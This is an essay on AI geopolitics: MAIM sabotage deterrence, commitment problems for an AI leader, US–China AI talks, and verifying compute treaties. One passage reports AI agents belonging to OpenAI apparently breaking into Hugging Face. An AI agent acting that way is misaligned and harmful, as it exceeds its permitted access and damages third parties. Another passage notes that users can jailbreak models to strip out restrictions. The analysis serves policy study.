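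Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern red lines. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor and explain the line. He doubts that recursion meets these conditions. AI does a little more of the work of AI research each year, so a state can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, even if nobody intended it. By the time the research is fully automated, rivals may have very little time left to respond.

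Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, states can't tell when to carry out the threat, which makes it less believable. Abecassis thinks they could avoid this problem only by threatening something else, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI.

The reply is that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly when NATO would shoot one down, but the risk presumably makes Russian pilots more careful. A first, mild act of sabotage could also show the leading state where its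 rival draws the line.

This removes the need for precision, but monitoring remains a problem. When hackers black out a city or a jet crosses a border, everyone can see what happened, and the only doubt is how the victim will respond. Rivals may not know whether recursion has happened at all. Espionage could break the circle by providing enough evidence for the first threats, and inspections could follow. But those first threats would be based on the poorest information and made before either side had learned how the other reacts.

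Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in one place. Outsiders can see these activities more easily, but a great deal of harmless AI needs both, so an early line would deprive states of much of what they want AI for. A late line spares most ordinary uses but is hard to monitor.

### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Many acts of sabotage would only cause a delay. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the most famous attack of this kind, probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but neither stopped the other. He concedes that this is a small sample.

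Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, conclude that deterrence might slow AI progress for a time but could not halt it permanently. Nuclear warheads work in much the same way as they did in 1970, but AI technology keeps changing. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need less equipment to reach a given level of capability. Eventually they may manage without giant data centres, which would leave fewer obvious targets for sabotage.

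Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. They add that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years, and that a leader that hardens its data centres has less money and time for research. Their critics have shown that sabotage would probably not end a determined project, but that may not matter to a defender who only wants to buy time.

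It matters more for deterrence, because the leader will compare the chance of success with the alternative. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leading state, sabotage costs it 20 and staying put is worth 30. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, and the state otherwise wins, the expected value of trying is

100 × (1 − *s*) − 20 × *s* = 100 − 120*s*.

The threat deters the state only if this is less than 30, so *s* must be more than about 58 percent. If the project also brings 15 in ordinary benefits whatever happens, such as better software for business, *s* must be more than about 71 percent. Other changes to the example also move the threshold.

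| Assumption | Sabotage must succeed more than |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 58% of the time |
| The project also brings 15 in ordinary benefits whatever happens | 71% |
| The state could get the same 15 without crossing the line | 58% |
| Sabotage destroys the 15 as well | 63% |
| No ordinary benefits, but the state rebuilds and tries again until it wins | 78% |
| No ordinary benefits, and staying put is worth nothing because the rival races ahead | 83% |

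The probability *s* includes the chance that rivals notice the project. If they notice 80 percent of projects and stop 80 percent of those, they stop 64 percent overall. That is enough to deter in the basic example, but not if the project brings ordinary benefits that survive the attack.

Leaving ordinary competition open helps MAIM here. A state that can have business software and medical research without seeking dominance has less to gain from seeking it, so the threshold falls back to 58 percent. A general ban on advanced AI would lose this advantage.

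The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected in a 2025 commentary that halting a project would leave a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. In the example, staying put would then be worth −20, and nothing short of certain sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a state towards safer methods and force it to spend on protection. Those effects would be useful, but they are a more modest aim than preventing the bid.

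Another problem is that a smaller prize makes the state easier to deter but also gives its rivals less reason to risk an attack. If winning is worth only 60, for example, a 38 percent chance of sabotage is enough to deter the state.

### Keeping a limited attack limited

An attack on data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who took this threat seriously might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as evidence that ambiguous deterrence works. If it does, it may also protect American AI projects from Chinese sabotage.

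Even a small risk of war can make sabotage a worse choice than waiting. As a rough calculation, suppose China rates the harm from American dominance at 100 and the harm from war at 1,000. If China sees a 30 percent chance that a project will lead to American dominance, and sabotage works 60 percent of the time, the expected benefit of sabotage is 18. Waiting is then the better choice if sabotage has more than a 1.8 percent chance of starting a war.

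The RAND commentary, which Mazarr summarises, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also warns that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. A frightened state might attack with or without a doctrine, and in their view an agreed escalation ladder at least gives it something milder to try first. This is a strong reply if governments are already inclined to attack. If they aren't, teaching them to regard a rival's data centre as a threat to their survival could create the danger MAIM is supposed to manage. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden moment of defeat, which suggests the inclination to attack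 is still weak.

They also reply that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the project is ruined either way. That is true if the aim is only denial, but the escalation ladder works only if the leading state knows who attacked it and why. After a covert attack, it can't tell whose red line it has crossed or what would make the attacks stop, and it might retaliate against the wrong country.

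Delaney combines these doubts in a single estimate. He gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it feared disempowerment, would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Together with his 70 percent for the fear itself, this makes

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Raising all three guesses by ten points gives a result of 39 percent, and lowering them by ten points gives 15 percent. Even someone who thinks each step is more likely than not should therefore doubt that the whole sequence will occur.

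### A data centre with two jobs

The data centre that trains a dangerous model may also run a hospital's records or a bank's fraud checks. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that its owner may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended. In the sabotage example, an attack that also destroys the ordinary benefits deters better because it lowers the threshold from 71 to 63 percent, but it harms far more people who have nothing to do with superintelligence.

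Hendrycks and colleagues hope to reduce the problem by sparing data centres that only serve consumers. But AI systems doing research could run on the same kind of chips as AI customer-service agents. If rivals promised to spare consumer services, a state planning a recursion would have good reason to run it in the same data centres. Moving data centres to remote places would save lives in an attack, but it would not separate the two kinds of work, because a data centre in the desert can serve a bank in New York.

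Wildeford and Delaney also mention a possible agreement to make AI development infrastructure more specialised. If training centres could not easily serve customers, outsiders could recognise them and sabotage would do less damage to the economy. Missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart through similar specialisation. Owners would have to give up some of the flexibility that makes their chips profitable in order to make their centres easier to attack.

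The tools of sabotage are also dual-use. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare to disrupt its data centres, because this is their normal work. This makes the threat easy to maintain, since everyday operations keep the hackers' skills current in a way that reserving them for a crisis would not.

For the same reason, the victim can't easily tell what an intruder intends. Arnold notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get ahead. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney goes further and suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably sabotage, since it narrows the leader's advantage. On that view, much ordinary espionage is already on the escalation ladder, and a state could climb the first rung without meaning to threaten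 anyone.

### What the pace of 2026 changes

Rapid AI progress has already crossed one possible red line. According to MIRI, an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* listed highly sophisticated cyberattack as a critical capability, along with expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber abilities OpenAI rates "Critical", seems to be capable of such cyberattacks. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged it, though covert sabotage might have escaped notice. Hendrycks and Khoja also put more weight on recursion than on hacking. But states seem to have let a rival's company cross one dangerous threshold, much as critics who warned of salami slicing expected.

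The new models also change the prospects for cyber sabotage. The same skill helps both attackers and defenders, but the owner of the best model can use it first. The leader's defences may be strongest just when its rivals most want to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very hard to hack, missiles may be the only threat rivals have left. Some RAND researchers would welcome stronger defences, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies on resilience, whereas MAIM relies on vulnerability.

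AI agents have also made it harder to assume that a government is behind every attack on an AI company. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had been Chinese and the victim an American laboratory, Washington might have spent those four days deciding how to respond to sabotage that the Chinese government had not ordered.

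The evidence on whether anyone is about to gain a decisive lead is more reassuring. In cyber skills, at least, open-weight models are catching up with the frontier, which doesn't suggest that a leader is pulling out of reach. But if AI begins to do most AI research, a lag of a few months could matter much more, and rivals would have less time to decide how to respond.

Political leaders have meanwhile made winning the AI race sound more valuable. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece, recounts that on 13 September President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". An executive order of November 2025 had already compared the urgency of America's AI effort to that of the Manhattan Project. A Chinese official who reads such statements has more reason to believe the first premise of MAIM, despite Fearon's argument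 about submarines. The Standard calls for the two governments to agree on strict containment for models that improve themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja chose a similar line, and each government would still need a way to tell whether the other had crossed it.

Sabotage may be most likely in a crisis that starts over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a confrontation over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. If China and the United States were already fighting there, Delaney notes, an attack on American data centres would seem less outlandish. Either side might then bomb the other's data centres because they help the enemy's war effort, even if neither was close to superintelligence.

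## Promising not to exploit an AI lead

A state that leads in AI can threaten to retaliate if a rival attacks its data centres. This threat may not deter a rival that expects to lose almost everything once the leader's AI is ready. Suppose the rival would lose 100 from retaliation and expects to lose 80 by waiting. An attack that prevents the second loss would leave it only 20 worse off than waiting would. The leader could threaten harsher retaliation, or it could reduce the rival's expected loss from waiting by convincing the rival that it won't exploit its lead.

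Deterrence therefore needs assurance, a credible promise not to harm a rival that complies. Such a promise is unusually hard to believe when it concerns AI, because the leader makes the promise while rivals can still hurt the leader, but must keep it after they may have lost that ability.

### The commitment problem

James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever fight, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Both sides could avoid that loss by agreeing on roughly the division they expect from a war. One of his answers was that a state whose power is growing can't bind itself to a deal. It may sincerely offer its rival a fair share today, but both sides know it will soon be strong enough to take more. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war for this reason even if the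 two sides understand each other perfectly.

Suppose a leader and a follower share a prize worth 1 a year. Both value next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, the following year's at 0.81, and so on. Keeping the whole prize for ever is then worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the follower fights now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole prize permanently, and the war reduces its payoff by 1. Once the leader has better AI, the follower can keep only 10 percent of the prize.

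| What the follower does | What this is worth to it |
|---|---|
| Fights now | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| Waits, taking the whole prize this year and 10 percent afterwards | 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 |
| Waits, taking half the prize this year and 40 percent afterwards | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 4.1 |

The leader can't secure peace with a concession this year alone, because even giving the follower this year's whole prize would leave it with less than half of what it expects from war. Promising the follower 40 percent of the prize in later years would be enough, and the leader would still get 5.9, compared with 4 from a war with the same odds and cost. But once the leader is ahead, it could cut the follower's share to 10 percent, and the extra 0.3 a year would be worth 3. The follower therefore has reason to believe the promise only if the leader would lose more than 3 by breaking it.

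### What a promise of restraint would cover

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to exploit an AI lead. It defines "trampling" as exploiting a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under a strategy of restraint, the United States would show that it wouldn't trample its rivals even if its AI made this easy.

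Like MAIM, this promise is much less restrictive than holding AI for deterrence only, because the United States could still use AI in ordinary competition and try to stay ahead. It would give up only the most extreme use of its lead.

Some Americans might see even this as an undue concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that it would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely, and that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. They also consider whether a government can speak for the private companies that build most American AI. Rivals may not see much difference between the companies and the government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

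A rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it would be very hard to reassure. But a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would trample anyone. Suppose that the follower in the example keeps half the prize unless the leader exploits its lead, and that it puts the chance of exploitation at *q*. Waiting is then worth

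0.5 + 0.9 × 10 × (0.5 − 0.4*q*) = 5 − 3.6*q*,

which is more than the 4 it expects from war as long as *q* is below about 28 percent. A promise that reduced the follower's estimate from 35 to 25 percent would prevent the war, even though the follower still saw one chance in four of betrayal.

The promise also needn't last forever if the follower expects to catch up. Even if the follower were certain that the leader would exploit its lead for three years before each side's share returned to half, it would still slightly prefer waiting to fighting. It would fight if it expected the exploitation to last four years.

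### Why a costly gesture may prove little

Governments often try to show good faith by doing something expensive. In the usual theory, this reveals a state's intentions because only a sincere state will spend the money. Patell and Guest argue that this fails when a decisive advantage is at stake, because an aggressive state wants to avoid an early war at least as much as a restrained one does. In the example, an aggressive leader that avoids war can later take an extra 3, so it would pay more for peace than a leader that means to keep its word. Other states can therefore learn from money spent in advance only that the leader doesn't want to be attacked, which they already knew.

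A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise is more useful. In Patell and Guest's formal model, an aggressive state gains *V* from exploiting its advantage and loses *m* by breaking its word, so it holds back only if *m* is at least *V*. The penalty could be damage to its reputation. They cite a survey experiment suggesting that fear of public disapproval can make assurances credible. But American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary and made the country richer. Other governments usually punish a liar by refusing to deal with it later, which might not matter to a state that dominated them all.

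Patell and Guest give two reasons why evidence of a state's good intentions today may be a poor guide to its future behavior. In what they call the power shift problem, a penalty that looks large now may be small to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. In the type shift problem, the state's aims change, either because new officials take over or because the same officials come to like having so much power. A rival could therefore fear the next president even if it correctly judges that the current one is peaceful.

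### Measures a government could take now

No single measure solves both problems, so Patell and Guest suggest combining several. The table lists their main proposals, with rough judgements of how convincing and costly each would be.

| Measure | How convincing would it be? | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Slightly, because an aggressive state would say the same things | Low |
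| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Slightly, because they can leave or change their minds | Low |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into AI models' instructions | Slightly, because developers can retrain the models | Low |
| More oversight of secret AI weapons | Moderately, if Congress is willing to object | Some loss of secrecy |
| Requiring Congress to approve a first strike | Moderately, if the law covers AI-enabled attacks | Slower decisions in a crisis |
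| Depositing valuable assets abroad | Potentially very, if the deposit is large enough | High |
| Weapons that can fire only in reply to an attack | Potentially very, if rivals can check them all | Very high |
| Automatic penalties for a first strike | Potentially very, if nobody can disable or trick them | Very high |

Developers already write model specifications, which describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has promised in the UN Charter. This addition would carry little weight as a statement of intent, but if every American model reliably refused to help subjugate another country, the promise would be guaranteed, because the government would lack the tools to break it.

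That guarantee is far beyond present techniques, because users can jailbreak models or, if they have the weights, retrain them. Rivals would also need to know that there was no secret model without the restriction. Even a restricted model might make an innocent scientific discovery that someone else turned into a weapon, or help build an unrestricted successor. To prevent this, developers would have to keep the model away from much useful research. The Pentagon might also resist such limits, as it resisted Anthropic's.

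Other measures concern the Pentagon's Special Access Programs, which protect its most secret weapons. The defence secretary can exempt a programme from normal reporting, so that only a few senior members of Congress and their staff learn about it. Patell and Guest would forbid such exemptions for weapons derived from AI. The Pentagon could also declare that it would use these weapons only to respond to aggression. Of the measures available now, this would come closest to a deterrence-only role, though it would cover particular weapons and not AI in general. As with a no-first-use pledge for nuclear weapons, no one could verify the declaration before it was broken. It might also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States was about to have such weapons.

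Congress could make a first strike harder to order. Under current law, a president who sends forces into hostilities without its approval must report within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days, by which time an AI-enabled attack could be over. A failed bill from 2014 would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An automated strike might meet neither condition. The president can also limit notice of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders, and in some cases delay telling anyone in Congress. Closing these gaps would slow an aggressive president and make a breach more obvious to the public. It would do less if Congress also wanted to exploit the country's lead.

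### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

The more speculative measures are meant to penalize betrayal heavily enough to matter even to a state with a decisive advantage. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. In the example, the assets would have to be worth more than 3 to the leader when it was tempted to break the promise. If AI had made its economy ten times larger by then, a deposit that had seemed enormous might seem small.

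Another problem is when to return the assets, since an aggressive state could wait until it had them back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest leaving AI chips in another country indefinitely. The United States could run its models on them over a network, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. A state strong enough to overpower a rival might be able to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host at the same time as the rival, before anyone destroyed the chips. The arrangement would also put some of America's most sensitive equipment within easy reach of foreign spies.

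In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A weapon that could fire only after an enemy attack would be limited by design to deterrence. But it would have to detect attacks, and its owner might fake one to unlock it, or an enemy might hide one to keep it locked. Rivals would also have to check the owner's whole arsenal, because a country with a thousand locked missiles and a thousand ordinary ones could attack with the ordinary ones.

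A simpler lock would disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace. The lock would only need to detect the missile's location, which is much easier than determining who started a war. But the missile couldn't be used to retaliate against that country either, so a state that put these locks on all its missiles would lose its deterrent against that country along with its ability to attack it.

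Automatic penalties would take effect after the promise was broken. For example, a switch could cut off power to key military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. If a participant complained that Iran was breaking the terms, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025. The deal shows that governments can accept penalties that need no fresh agreement, but other countries imposed the penalty on Iran. A powerful state would have to build a switch against itself and trust that an enemy couldn't trigger it by faking the evidence.

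Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they don't claim that it should. They present these measures as options for a time when preventive war seems close.

### What a nuclear-armed rival already has

The example assumes the follower can keep only 10 percent once the leader is ahead. Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues gives reasons to think a nuclear-armed follower would keep much more. He compares conflicts between conventional powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which the weaker side can win by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war than its opponent.

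Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny fraction of its economy. American superiority in nearly every kind of weapon has not given Washington any noticeable ability to make the Kim government stop building nuclear weapons. He expects the same to be true of a country that used AI to become vastly richer than its rivals.

If nuclear weapons let the follower keep about 39 percent of the prize, it has no reason to fight and doesn't need a promise. Nuclear weapons on both sides also make war more damaging. If the damage to the follower is 4 instead of 1, fighting is worth only 1, so even the low payoff of 1.9 from waiting is better.

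Fearon's argument is reassuring about conquest but less so about smaller losses. For instance, he thinks better targeting might help China early in an attack on Taiwan. His argument also offers no reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons. These countries have the most to fear from a dominant AI power but are the least able to threaten it with a preventive war, so if that power offered assurances only to protect itself, it would have little reason to include them.

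A government may also be frightened even if it is safe in theory. Fearon suggests that a state worried about missile defence could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory and hide them there. This might restore its deterrent, but it would be dreadful for everyone, and a state with an AI lead should be willing to make some sacrifice for assurances that make it less likely.

### Promising not to attack first

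The follower can make a promise too. Under MAIM, states would be ready to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack them. The United States would also use its new AI capabilities with visible restraint, so that others would not conclude that it meant to subjugate them.

The follower has to keep its promise before the leader has to keep its own. In the example, a follower that holds back gives up a war worth 4 and gets at most 1.9 if the leader then breaks its promise. A pledge not to attack AI projects therefore favours the leader unless something makes the leader's later restraint believable.

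Mazarr's answer depends on AI improving gradually and unevenly. If neither the United States nor China ever gets far enough ahead to break its word safely, each can keep rewarding or punishing the other's conduct. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, therefore adds better intelligence on rivals' AI, continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. To become more resilient, the United States would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, improve its cybersecurity and prepare society to cope with disruption.

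Frelinger and Mueller rely even less on trust. Their AGI Rideout strategy is to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. It is meant to avoid disaster whichever path AI takes, without restricting AI progress or trying to win the race.

In the example, the leader can prevent war by making its AI industry resilient enough to cut the follower's chance of winning from 50 to 25 percent. Fighting is then worth only 1.5 to the follower, so it will wait. But the follower still expects to lose most of what it has and will look for another way out. If it also becomes resilient enough to keep about 39 percent despite the leader's better AI, it no longer needs the leader's promise. Resilience is therefore most stabilising when both sides have it, though the leader would have to accept gaining less from its lead.

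Rewards could help as well. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller includes agreements to share technology among the ways to make peace more attractive than an attack. Sharing technology has an advantage over promising future payments, because a country can stop paying but can't make a rival forget how a technology works. But the country would be giving away part of the lead it was promising not to exploit, and its rival might use the technology for weapons.

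### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to make promises about AI, but none of them covers exploiting an AI lead. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by agreeing. The agreement also leaves both free to use AI for advice. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries during the American operation against Iran in spring 2026, even though humans still controlled nuclear weapons.

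The next agreement came in September 2026. The two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would be much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after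 the talks included it. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more vaguely that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Even under Bessent's version, an officer who approves hundreds of targets without checking them is "involved", and neither side has said publicly what counts as a major operation. More importantly, the promise restricts who makes the decision but not what they may decide, so a president who personally ordered an AI-enabled attack to subjugate China would be keeping it. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead of China, and four days earlier the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips.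 Neither breaches the agreement, but the agreement would do little to reassure a Chinese official worried about an American lead.

### What talking can achieve without verification

The September agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks treats it as a set of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other's actions. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent misunderstandings. In 1972 the two navies adopted rules to avoid dangerous incidents at sea. Neither measure required the superpowers to trust each other or give up any weapons.

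Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The measures can still be useful when a country stops complying, because a rival's sudden failure to answer or report may be an early warning.

An AI incident channel would be most useful for accidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company in the same way, Washington could tell Beijing that the break-in was not an attack and help to stop it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would give such an assurance today. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the assurance would need to come with evidence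 the other side could check, such as records of what the agents did or their prompt shutdown.

This doesn't solve the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has misunderstood anything, because the follower is right that the leader will soon be able to take more. Better communication can help to the extent that the follower overestimates the danger, and Patell and Guest's argument about uncertainty suggests that this could sometimes be enough. Regular meetings would also give rivals fresh evidence as officials change, which a single declaration can't do.

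Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent was still describing the incident channel as yet to be established, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The follow-up dialogue had also not taken place by the end of the summit. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from 聯合新聞網, says that the two governments confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, described it as scheduled for that month.

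玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November AI talks from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that China and the United States first need a common definition of a major risk. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one of them fails to report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to have these discussions, according to an AFP report carried by The Straits Times. But Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

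## Verifying how AI is used

Governments would be more willing to limit AI by treaty if they could check that others were complying. Engineers have made progress on such checks. For example, they can measure the current a chip draws and reproduce a model's answers exactly on a different chip. These methods show how much computing a country does and which models it runs. To verify a promise to use AI only for deterrence, inspectors would also have to know why the country runs those models.

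### What a treaty could restrict

A treaty could restrict at least five things, listed here roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| What the treaty restricts | Example of a rule | What inspectors must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Neither side may own more than a million advanced AI chips | How many chips exist and who has them |
| Size of a training run | Neither side may start a run above an agreed size without declaring it | What the chips did over several months |
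| A model's capabilities | Neither side may build a model that can design a pathogen | How every finished model performs on tests |
| Where a model runs | Neither side may run a frontier model in its nuclear command system | Which computers hold a copy of the weights |
| Purpose of use | Each side may use AI to attack networks only in reply to an attack | Why someone requested the work and what they did with the result |

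Purpose is the hardest to check because the same computation can be used for permitted or forbidden purposes. If an engineer at a power company and an officer in a foreign cyber unit ask a model to find flaws in the same grid-control software, the chips do the same calculations for both. Measuring the chips can't reveal that the engineer plans to repair the flaws and the officer plans to exploit them in a war.

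Nuclear inspectors could sometimes tell banned weapons from permitted ones by measuring a physical difference. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who give this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, know of no comparable measurement that would reveal what harm an AI system might do.

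Using a model also takes far less equipment than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), the fullest survey of verification methods, therefore concentrates on work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for 90 days provide 4.3 million chip-hours. One of the AI Security Institute's long test attacks on a simulated company network cost about $85, enough to rent roughly 40 chip-hours at $2 each. An inspection system that could detect only computing on the scale of millions of chip-hours could miss 100,000 such attacks.

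### Chip registers and site inspections

Only a few plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could build a chip register by recording each chip as it left the factory, along with its buyer and destination. They could later visit data centres to count a random sample, and use cameras to check that nobody moved chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start physical inspections immediately if they let each other in. This kind of access has a good precedent. According to *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked an American plant in Utah.

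A server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message, which the chip answers using a secret key. Because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the server sent its message must have come from within 300 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection before governments can rely on this method.

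A register would miss smuggled chips and chips sold before it began. Outsiders can find large data centres more easily than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 7,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and power use doesn't easily distinguish the smaller ones from hospitals, hotels or cold-storage warehouses. A 0.1-megawatt site could hold about 70 chips, far too few to train a frontier model but plenty to run one.

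Counting chips exposes fewer technical secrets than any other method. It would reveal where a country's AI chips are, which could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. However, a chip count doesn't show how the chips are used, so a ceiling on chips would restrict both hospitals and hackers.

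### Telling training from running a model

Inspectors who know where the chips are can try to find out whether someone is using them to train a model. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), training can produce a rhythm of about 0.9 cycles a second and fine-tuning one of about 0.5, while running a finished model produces no such rhythm. But if the equipment that delivers the power smooths out fluctuations near the rhythm's frequency, the signal disappears and the rest of the power use looks normal. A government that wanted to cheat could presumably install such equipment on purpose.

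Measuring each chip directly might work better. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 chips draw during training, ordinary use and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings include training hidden within what the operator declared as ordinary use. This is a more realistic test than comparing only honest examples, because inspectors have to worry about deception.

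*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using power use, network traffic and readings from the chips. Power use alone is less informative because climate simulations and financial modelling can look much the same as training. According to the survey, no published study has measured how often power-based detection misidentifies other work as training.

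Scher and Thiergart propose making large secret training runs impractical. An operator could link 128 chips with fast connections but allow only a slow connection to the outside. Text takes little bandwidth, so the chips could still serve users. But groups of chips would have to exchange enormous updates to train a large model together. A full update for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, is two terabytes. Sending it once at one megabyte a second would take 23 days, and training requires many updates. Engineers can compress the updates, but the limit would still make training much slower.

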